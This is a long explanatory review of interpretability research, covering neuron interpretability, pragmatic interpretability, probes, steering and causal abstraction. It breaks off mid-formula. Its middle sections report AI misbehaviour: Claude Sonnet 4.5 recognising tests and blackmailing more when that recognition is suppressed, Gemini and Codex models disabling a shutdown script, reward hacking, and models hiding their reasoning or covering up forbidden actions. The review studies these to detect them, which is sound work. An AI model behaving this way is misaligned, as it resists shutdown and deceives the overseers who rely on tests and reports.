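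Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in early 2025. It splits a network's weights into components that must add up to the original weights. Each component should be simple, and few should be active on any one input. The method uses gradients to estimate how much the output depends on each component, keeps the top few, and checks that the model gives nearly the same output with only those. It took a lot of compute because each component was as large as the whole network, and its results depended heavily on the settings. The gradient estimates could also be inaccurate, for the same reason as in attribution patching.

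Stochastic parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published later that year, replaces the estimate with random ablation. It breaks each weight matrix W into subcomponents of the simplest possible kind, each the product of one column u and one row vᵀ (mathematicians call such a matrix rank-one). For an input x, training minimises

‖W − Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ‖² + β₁ D(x) + β₂ Σ_c g_c(x)^p.

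- The first term makes the subcomponents add up to the real weights.
- g_c(x) is a number between 0 and 1, predicted by a small extra network, for how much the model needs subcomponent c on this input. The last term pushes these numbers towards zero.
- D(x) is the difference between the model's normal output and its output when each subcomponent is multiplied by m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c, where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1.
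- β₁, β₂ and p are constants that set the balance.

A subcomponent stays at full strength if g_c is 1. If g_c is 0, its strength is set randomly between zero and full, so the output must not depend on it. Random strengths reveal errors that plain removal would miss. For example, if two subcomponents contribute +5 and −5, removing both changes nothing, so they look irrelevant. Setting the first to 0.9 of its strength and the second to 0.2 leaves 3.5, which shows that the model needs them to cancel.

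The early tests used toy networks whose mechanisms were already known. In the network that compresses five features into two numbers, the attribution-based method found one component for each feature. It also separated the functions in a network that computed more functions than it had neurons, and pieced together a mechanism spanning two layers. The stochastic method recovered the known mechanisms more accurately and could handle somewhat larger networks.

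Decompositions have since reached a language model with 67 million parameters, still nearly 500 times smaller than the open model Qwen3-32B. At this scale the many subcomponents have to be grouped into mechanisms, and it is not obvious how. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared ways of grouping them while keeping everything else fixed. A simple rule, which groups subcomponents that the model needs on the same inputs, worked better than the one he had expected to be best, which groups subcomponents that affect the model's output in similar ways. The simple rule also held up against the more elaborate alternatives he tried on the language model.

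That result is useful in practice, but it means the groups partly reflect correlation. Two mechanisms that the model always uses together would end up in one group. A decomposition also only lists parts, so a researcher still has to work out the order in which they act on a given prompt.

Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, doubts that one method will be enough. He says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that he expects researchers to use parameter decomposition for attention and another tool for the residual stream. He thinks MLPs are already fairly sparse and tractable, which is close to what his colleague Cammarata set out to show.

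### The cat-and-car neuron, reread

Cammarata helped persuade the field that neurons are hard to interpret. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, which described a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several apparently unrelated things. Researchers usually attributed such neurons to superposition and used sparse autoencoders to address the problem.

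In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now says that he and others misread this evidence. When he looked at the old images again for what they had in common, he saw a V shape. The neuron also fires for fox faces, V-shaped flames and the corner of a pool table, and round shapes inhibit it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, it was clarified in a revision of 30 October that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape connects them.

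Cammarata also withdraws a second example from *Zoom In*, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. The researchers had thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

His alternative to superposition is recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns during training to detect things related to what it already detects, then things related to those. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things. Another neuron, in a leading language model, fired on "pr" and also on scrambled-looking strings in web addresses, which turned out to contain words with "pr"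 once decoded.

The two explanations differ in why things share a neuron. Under superposition, those things are unrelated, so knowing one gives almost no help in predicting the others. Under recursive generalization, a network combines related things, and a shortage of neurons makes each one cover a broader category. For example, one neuron might respond to all cars, while a larger network would have one for each type of car.

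Cammarata tested this by retraining InceptionV1. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original. After he made architectural changes like those newer networks use to help their deep layers learn, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, with the same number of parameters and training data. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons but did not seem to mix unrelated things. This is his best evidence against superposition in that model, because having fewer neurons should have made the mixing worse. It is less clear whether this result applies to language models, which deal with far more concepts than an image classifier.

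Part of the dispute also comes from treating polysemantic neurons and superposition as the same thing. Suppose a network has two features and two neurons, and one neuron computes the features' sum while the other computes their difference. Both neurons look mixed, although the network has as many neurons as features and the features don't overlap, so mixed neurons are weak evidence for superposition. Conversely, even if every neuron represented a single feature, there could still be superposition in the residual stream. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons that all write to a residual stream of 5,120 channels, so their output directions have to overlap. The stream may then hold more features than it has channels, which is closer to what Elhage and colleagues studied in their toy models.

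### How many neurons have one job

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

A pole is one end of a neuron's range. In many recent language models, a neuron's activation is SiLU(g) × u, where g and u are two weighted sums of the residual stream. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings strongly negative ones close to zero, so g acts as a gate. If g is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when u is 2 and about −5.7 when u is −2. If g is −4, the activation is close to zero unless u is very large in magnitude. The neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the stream, so it can push the stream in either of two opposite directions.

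The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron that fires strongly on the Titanic also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, so the figure changes with the weakest activation the auditor includes. It also depends on whether similar idioms in two languages count as one job or two. Cammarata says the number should serve only as a rough guide, and that he cares more about why things share a neuron.

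A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model, and found only 1.7% of its neurons interpretable by the project's most generous measure. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata has now re-examined GPT-2 XL and thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Most of the increase from 1.7% to 90% therefore comes from better tools and a different standard, not from newer models having more interpretable neurons.

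In the more ambitious part of the essay, Cammarata suspects that understanding a whole network may be easier than picking out only the part that matters most. Someone who searches directly for "deception", for instance, may miss the smaller mechanisms that make it up. He compares interpretability to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each placed piece limits where the others can go. If researchers know what the neurons feeding into an unknown neuron detect, and what the neurons it feeds into do, few explanations of the unknown one will fit. He thinks larger models also help, because their neurons are narrower and easier to recognise. He calls the idea that this approach could be most of what interpretability needs highly speculative. One weakness is that wrong labels constrain their neighbours as much as right ones do, so a set of labels can be consistent and still be mistaken.

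### Nanda's objections

Some people at OpenAI greeted the essay as a historic result. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

He and Cammarata agree about which images make the cat-and-car neuron fire. Whether "V shape" is a good label depends on how the rest of the network uses the neuron's output. If later neurons use it as evidence of a pointed outline, one label is enough. If some use it as evidence of a cat and others as evidence of a car, depending on what else is active, then "V shape" leaves out information needed to trace the circuit.

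Nanda also worries about completeness. Understanding part of what a neuron does is easier than guaranteeing that nothing is missing, and a neuron that looks harmless could be dangerous in combination with others. His deliberately silly example in Hindustan Times is a neuron for pointed objects that, when it fires together with a representation of socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, so labelling each one is a large but feasible job. However, there are about 47 billion pairs, and a plan could involve more than two neurons. Nobody has shown that models contain hidden plans of this kind, and most pairs presumably never interact. But ruling such plans out requires knowing how neurons combine, which labels alone do not show.

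### Putting the claim to the test

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in November 2026. They studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so their results do not directly check the 90% figure. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

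The researchers used circuits to decide what counts as one meaning. Each time a neuron fired strongly, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output, and grouped similar cases into modes. Two texts that look unrelated belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same part in both. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

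The researchers then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested how well it predicted the neuron's behaviour. A second model that saw only the description could tell a passage on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, because the description "European languages" would also separate French from random text, even if the neuron responds only to French. In a harder test, the researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, token by token. This undid 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could undo. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

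Tigges and colleagues also found that the model depends mostly on strong activations. When they set the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons to zero on each token, the loss rose by only 2.9%. But in the earlier example, where a leading model has a loss of 2.0 and its predecessor 2.1, a 2.9% rise would erase more than half of the newer model's lead.

A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extends this test to 23 open models. It allows the same 2.9% rise in loss and asks how many neurons each model then has to keep. In the four families of dense models, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grows much faster than the share falls, so the number needed for each token goes up:

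| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In the reply, inneratom-ai also questions how typical Goodfire's model is. Tigges and colleagues did not ablate the one expert that is always on. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai had not checked whether this was also true of Goodfire's model, and planned a separate study of the 90% claim.

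### From labels to circuits

The figures in the table suggest that reading a whole computation neuron by neuron would be very hard. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, the largest Gemma 3 model would still use 286,000 of them to choose one token. But these figures are for predicting text in general, and a particular behaviour may need far fewer neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* finds that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. In a test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice.

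One advantage of tracing with neurons rather than transcoders is that it needs no error nodes for the MLPs, because an MLP's output is exactly the sum of what its neurons add. The disadvantage is that one neuron's effect on another again depends on what else is active, so researchers have to estimate it from gradients or measure it by intervention.

Labels can also miss what a neuron contributes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention the name. When they looked at what neurons add to the stream as well as what makes them fire, they found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or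 fewer of the cases they sampled. This result supports Cammarata's view of neurons more directly than a label based on activating texts does.

They also found that a model usually recalls a fact through many neurons. Researchers typically had to change a lot of them before the model got the fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to it. Each neuron may therefore be interpretable even though the path from the question to the answer is long and has several branches. Cammarata's essay makes a reasonable case that researchers can label most neurons, at least roughly, but offers much less evidence that they can trace how those neurons produce a long answer.

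The labels may be enough for some purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap picked neurons by what activates them and what they add, without training anything or tracing a path. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model.

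## The case for features, probes and steering without the full path

The neurons Shone and Dunlap studied could be used to detect harmful text and steer a model, although nobody had traced how the model used them. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind thinks much more of the field should work this way. The team previously aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the team now starts from a safety problem, measures its progress on that problem, and settles for an incomplete understanding of the model if that is enough.

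### Judging research by tasks

The team first picks an aim that would help the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well. Such aims usually concern future models, which nobody can test yet, so the researchers also choose a proxy task, a problem on a current model with a measurable result. For example, if the aim is to find hidden goals in future systems, they can give a current model a hidden goal and see whether colleagues who don't know it can find it. A proxy task is worth using only if success on it would convince the researchers that they were closer to their aim.

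Training data can contain a misleading cue that nobody can remove, such as signs that let a capable model recognise it is in training. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, supervised by the DeepMind team, studied this problem by putting a misleading cue in every training example and trying to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. Several ideas failed, but ablating the directions for the unwanted concepts during training worked. They used this method to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely.

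The team tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and probing, and turns to more complicated ones only when these fail. Researchers may also follow their curiosity for a limited time, ideally about two weeks. They should then look for a task that tests what they think they have found. The test can be a simple prediction, but it should not rest on interpretability's own concepts. Suppose a researcher thinks a direction represents the model's awareness of being tested. A sparse autoencoder feature that has causal effects and fires on texts about tests would be weak evidence for this. The evidence would be better if adding a vector made from test-related prompts changed how often the model resorts to blackmail.

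The team gives two main reasons for changing course. The first is that, unlike earlier models, current ones do things worth investigating, such as cheating on tasks or behaving differently in tests. The second is that progress towards complete explanations disappointed them. Sparse dictionaries still leave large errors, self-repair makes ablation results hard to interpret, and models designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming efficient enough to compete. Modern models also reason at length and use tools, whereas an attribution graph usually covers a single token. An agent that writes 5,000 tokens before it acts has run its network 5,000 times, with each token affecting the later ones.

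The team infers from the results so far that networks contain some legible structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also help performance. Interpretability has done well on the legible structure but made little progress on the tail. The team is willing to leave the tail unexplained, or just to limit the harm it could do. It does not rule out complete reverse engineering succeeding one day, but wants to judge that work by its results on tasks too.

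### A model that recognised its tests

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) draws on Anthropic's pre-release investigation of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. But the model had also become much better at noticing when it was being tested, and when it noticed, it chose the most ethical action.

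Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic looked at the model's activations. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, features for artificial or test-like situations were active when the model read emails designed to elicit blackmail. Tim Hua, who was working on a similar project, notes that such features had become active more often during the later stages of training. Lindsey's team steered the model with these features and with directions taken from pairs of prompts, one calling the scenario fiction and the other calling it real. They found each direction by subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's, much as researchers find a refusal direction. The two prompts differ in almost nothing else, so steering against this direction should make the rest of the network process the test more like a real situation.

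The model said much less often that it was being tested, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoder features did no better, although the DeepMind team says that a year earlier it would have expected them to make such an abstract concept easier to steer. Nobody worked out how the model recognised a test or how that recognition changed its choice.

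Several of the vectors stopped the model from talking about tests but did not increase blackmail, so the choice of vector mattered. The researchers could not just pick the one that produced the most misbehaviour, because that would select for misbehaviour rather than for the removal of test awareness. The vector might also contain something related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it made an otherwise well-behaved model act badly. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened but thinks it is important to check. The team also asks whether the vector represents tests or just fiction.

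The experiment showed that Sonnet 4.5's score of 0% depended on its recognising the tests. Anthropic needed to know this before release, and an incomplete explanation of the model's behaviour was enough to establish it. The 8% does not estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, because the tests are contrived. As Transformer points out, the model with its test awareness suppressed was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models.

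Test awareness does not always improve a model's behaviour, however. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) reports a study of models that often engage in "metagaming", or reasoning about how they are being evaluated. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, partly because of what they thought the tests were measuring. A commenter on the DeepMind post asked whether Anthropic could keep Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour at 0% by making it believe it was always in a test. OpenAI's finding suggests that this could make some models behave worse.

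### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping they would make any activation readable. It measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. The team now regards this as a mistake, because nobody knew what the measure meant. If a new design reduces the error from 20% to 15%, for example, it is unclear what researchers can do with it that they couldn't do before.

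The team predicted that a probe built from a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data than a plain probe, because it would have less chance to pick up accidental patterns. It tested this by training probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, and published the negative results in March 2025. Plain probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompts that were not in their training data. A probe on a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A probe on about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but was distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.

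The researchers also trained plain probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. These did worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the activations themselves, so the autoencoder had discarded something relevant. As a simplified example, if the activations are (3, 1) for a harmful prompt and (3, 0) for a harmless one, and the autoencoder reconstructs both as (3, 0), its error is small, but no probe can tell the two reconstructions apart.

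Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, making a model forget chosen knowledge. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites one partial exception to the poor results, a study in which probes on autoencoder features seemed better than plain probes at detecting personal information, though plain probes did better when the data were only in English.

Sparse autoencoders proved more useful when, unlike in these tasks, nobody had decided in advance what to look for. In another project that DeepMind's team supervised, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using them to study made-up answers when they came across features that seemed to track whether the model could recall facts about a person or thing. Steering with these features made the model invent answers when it would otherwise have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to simple questions. DeepMind's team cut back its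 work on sparse autoencoders because it thought the field was investing too much in them, not because it considered them useless.

These results are evidence against using a dictionary of features when a labelled dataset would be enough. They are weaker evidence against tracing paths, because a sparse autoencoder alone does not trace any, and the DeepMind team thinks the errors are far too large for such work to count as reverse engineering. But the team expects similar problems with transcoders, which most attribution graphs depend on.

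### A model that resisted being shut down

In another case, the team did not need to look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had to request each new problem with a command. According to the instructions, one of these requests would cause a shutdown before the model had finished. The model could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes did, even when the prompt included an explicit request to allow the shutdown.

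Gemini sometimes kept working on maths problems when it had been told to allow itself to be shut down, which looks like a desire for self-preservation. Researchers checked for a harmless explanation, starting with the model's written reasoning because examining the internals of such a large model takes a lot of resources. Gemini appeared to be confused, because it had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and could not do both. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied, and they ended the investigation.

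Changing the prompt is an intervention, so it provides causal evidence about what the behaviour depends on. It does not prove that the model was confused, since a model that preferred to keep running might also obey a firmer order. The claim of confusion relies on the model's written reasoning. The finding also does not extend to every model, because the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown with the clearer prompt. DeepMind's researchers could not examine those models, but they speculate that training on code may have made them tend to treat the script as a puzzle.

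DeepMind's team no longer thinks that methods that look inside a model are inherently more rigorous than those that don't. In its view, both kinds of evidence can mislead, and rigour comes from researchers trying to refute their own hypotheses and comparing several sources of evidence.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year after DeepMind's post, Anthropic announced a similar move. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the year before the update, the team shifted towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models' thinking at other levels of abstraction. The change is notable because Lindsey led the work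 on attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that people may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that read activations directly have therefore become more urgent. A second reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic needs to find out why and explain the causes publicly, and these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey also wants interpretability to help predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

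The first reason complicates DeepMind's advice to begin with written reasoning. Gemini's confusion was easy to find because the model wrote it down. If a later model processed the same instructions without writing out its reasoning, the researchers could still vary the prompt, but they would need another source of hypotheses.

Probes could detect some behaviours without a complete circuit. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating at the task. Goodfire trained probes that detect this signal as a model works.

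Anthropic has also tried to translate activations into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to understand. One copy, the verbaliser V, turns an activation h into a written description. The other, the reconstructor R, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training makes

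‖h − R(V(h))‖²

as small as possible, so the description has to carry information about h. Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was in a test but did not say so.

### What task scores can miss

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* doubts that research of this kind will keep producing understanding. It describes two standards for judging a project, which are whether it reveals something true about a model and whether it improves a chosen metric. Once projects have to beat methods needing fewer resources on that metric to survive, people eventually stop applying the first standard. The essay urges researchers to commit to one standard or the other.

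A natural language autoencoder uses a language model, called the verbaliser, to describe an activation in words. The method's developers acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of the activation led to which part of the description, and that the verbaliser may describe things the activation does not contain. Suppose an activation represents only that an email mentions blackmail. The verbaliser may add that the model reading the email suspects a test, because it has learned that the two often go together. A monitor relying on this description would then wrongly report that the model suspected a test.

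Training can still produce false descriptions, because it rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truth. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit's findings with independent methods, so the descriptions served as hypotheses for investigators to test. False descriptions are a much more serious problem for an automatic monitor whose reports nobody checks.

DeepMind's post predates this essay but contains part of an answer, which is that a task can measure understanding. It cites a project by Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, who compared a model trained to reason at length with the base model it came from. Token by token, the two models made mostly similar predictions, differing mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. If the text already contained "Wait", the base model could continue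 fairly well.

Venhoff and Arcuschin therefore suspected that training had taught the reasoning model when to backtrack more than how to do it. To test this, they let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack. At those points, a steering vector made the base model backtrack. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Here the two scoreboards agreed because the score tested a specific claim about what training had changed. Single examples do less to answer the essay's concern about which projects a whole field chooses to continue.

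Task scores may also favour methods that happen to work on current models. A commenter on the post gives the example of prefill attacks, in which a researcher writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. These attacks are among the best ways to extract secrets from current models. The commenter expects them to fail on smarter models that watch for them, and suggests testing methods on models deliberately trained to recognise the trick. In reply, those defending the post accepted such models for testing a specific prediction, but doubted that open-ended study of artificial models would reveal much about real ones, and preferred natural cases like Sonnet 4.5 when they exist.

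The DeepMind team warns of the same danger in its own programme. A lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching models that write "I should lie now", and still miss strategic deception. Unlearning is a real example, because developers often judge it by whether a model gets worse at answering questions about hazardous subjects. Shone and Dunlap examined models that had gone through unlearning on cybersecurity and found that most of the methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. The usual score can't distinguish the two, but looking at neurons helped. This supports the critics' complaint about scores, though the remedy did not involve a complete explanation of the model.

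Another commenter objects to choosing research by its expected effects, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world and might never have developed them if they had considered only plans likely to be useful within ten years. The post's authors agree that some of the field should follow its curiosity, but disagree among themselves about how much. They expect too many researchers to do so anyway because they enjoy it. A defender of their approach adds that most progress comes from incremental work.

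Gao's reply in favour of full understanding rests partly on the expectation that future AI will be very different. The DeepMind researchers think that if dangerous systems arrive soon, they will probably resemble current language models. If they don't, much of what reverse engineering has found may not carry over either. The researchers respond to the charge of giving up by saying that they have given up on complete reverse engineering but not on making AI safe.

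### Whether a complete explanation was ever possible

The DeepMind team changed its mind because of its experience. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has long been sceptical for a more general reason, which he and Laura Hiscott set out in a 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that large networks are complex systems, whose behaviour arises from interactions among a vast number of parts. Researchers rarely explain other such systems part by part. Meteorologists do not follow individual air molecules, and psychologists can predict a good deal about people without knowing what each neuron does. A leading model can take up terabytes of storage, and Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to expect that anyone could compress it into an explanation a person could grasp. They recommend working from the top down, starting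 with patterns of activity across many neurons.

Their preferred method is representation engineering, which Andy Zou, Hendrycks and others introduced in 2023. To study honesty, researchers collect a model's activations on many pairs of prompts that differ in whether they call for an honest answer. They subtract one set of activations from the other and find the direction along which these differences vary most. They can then use this direction for both monitoring and steering. Suppose the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the model's activations during an answer are (5, −5). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives a reading of 3 − 4 = −1, on the dishonest side. Adding twice the direction changes the activations to (6.2, −3.4) and the reading to +1. Researchers still have to test whether the answer also becomes more honest.

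The comparison with other complex systems has limits. Researchers can record every number in a network, change any of them and rerun it exactly, which nobody can do with the atmosphere or a brain. A particular task can also have a short explanation even when the whole network is complex. One example is the circuit that closes a string in Python code, although it comes from a model trained to be sparse. Meteorologists also still model causes, but at a coarse scale. Their forecasts calculate how heat, moisture and wind in one block of air, often kilometres wide, affect the next.

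## The case for causal explanations at a coarser level

Some researchers think a coarse explanation of a neural network can still be causal, which makes it a middle option between a complete circuit and a mere correlation. For example, a researcher might claim that a model first identifies the animal in a question and then retrieves its number of legs. Researchers can test both steps by intervening on the model, even if they don't know which heads and neurons carry them out.

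Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, defend coarser explanations by comparing networks with living things. A biologist can treat a nerve cell's firing as one step in a larger process, or explain the firing itself by the cell's ion channels. Both descriptions are mechanistic, and the better one depends on the biologist's purpose. Williams and colleagues would therefore judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, and they doubt that there is one true division. But a coarse description can be plausible and still not match what the network does, so researchers need a way to test it.

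### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a simple algorithm explains a network's behaviour. Geiger and colleagues developed it for neural networks, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory. A researcher writes down a candidate algorithm, matches each of its variables to a part of the network, and checks whether changing the part has the same effect as changing the variable.

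Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. The proposed algorithm does this in two steps:

S = x + y

output = S + z

The researcher suspects that a group of neurons holds S. Correct answers are not evidence for this, because a network that added y and z first would give the same totals. The researcher therefore uses an interchange intervention, running the network on one input (the base) but replacing the group's activations with those from a run on another input (the source). This is a form of activation patching in which the researcher can use the algorithm to predict the exact result.

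If the base is 1, 2, 3 and the source is 5, 4, 0, the algorithm takes S from the source and z from the base, so the output should be 12. Other hypotheses about the neurons predict different outputs:

| What the neurons hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| y + z | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| x alone | 5 + 2 + 3 = 10 |
| The final total | 9 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 |

One swap could give 12 by chance, so the definition covers all of them. Let N be the network, A the algorithm and P the part of the network matched to S. In the form that *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses, A abstracts N if, for every base b and source s,

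N(b, with P set to its value on s) = A(b, with S set to its value on s).

If the algorithm has several intermediate variables, the algorithm and the network must also agree when the researcher swaps any of those. The definition doesn't restrict how the neurons compute S, so the explanation would be equally correct whether they used two layers or ten.

A network can give the right answer on every input and still fail this test. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) works through an example in which a swap changes the output differently from what the algorithm predicts. Real networks rarely match perfectly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. As *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out, it is an old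 question in the philosophy of science whether a simple account that is right 94% of the time can explain more than a complicated one that is right 99%.

A network may also spread a variable over several neurons. Suppose two neurons hold S + 2z and 2S − z, and the next layer recovers the total from both. On the base above they hold 9 and 3, and on the source they hold 9 and 18. The algorithm predicts that swapping S will give an output of 12. Swapping the first neuron leaves the output at 6, and swapping the second gives 9, so neither neuron alone holds S. But the pair of activations is S times (1, 2) plus z times (2, −1), and these two directions are at right angles, so we can swap the amount along (1, 2) without changing z. This gives activations of 15 and 15 and the predicted output of 12.

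Distributed alignment search finds such directions by learning a rotation of the activations. It adjusts the rotation so that swapping values along the rotated directions produces the same output as the algorithm as often as possible. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied this method to Alpaca, a language model far larger than the toy networks used to illustrate the method.

### When the matching is too flexible

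A powerful search may find a good match whatever the network does. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they allow any reversible map instead of a rotation.

The main assumption is that the network's activations differ for every input. The activations then identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can use them to look up x and y, supply their sum, and, after a swap, return whatever activations lead to the predicted output. In that case the map does the addition, and the network may never have represented x + y.

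This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues matched untrained language models with random weights to an algorithm for the indirect object task, and the interchange intervention accuracy reached 100%. They also found near-perfect matches for the smallest Pythia models, which cannot do the task.

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this problem decades ago. They argued that if one may freely choose how to map physical states to computational ones, the claim that an object runs a certain program becomes trivial. The usual reply is to restrict the mapping, and it works here too. Sutter and colleagues agree that the problem does not arise if researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations, because these are too simple to contain the answers.

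The reply assumes that networks store features as directions. There is growing evidence that they store some features in other ways, which a linear search could miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible a map to allow. Researchers can at least run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy scores just as high, the trained network's score is not evidence of what it has learned. Researchers can also measure how complex the map has to be, since simpler and simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as the Pythia models trained.

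### The Jacobian lens

Causal abstraction tests an algorithm that a researcher has already proposed. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) introduces a tool that can suggest what the intermediate variables are. The tool, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, turns an activation into a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later in the text.

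A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here it records how much each number in the residual stream after the last layer changes when a number in the stream at an earlier layer rises slightly. For each layer ℓ, the researchers averaged these tables:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t)

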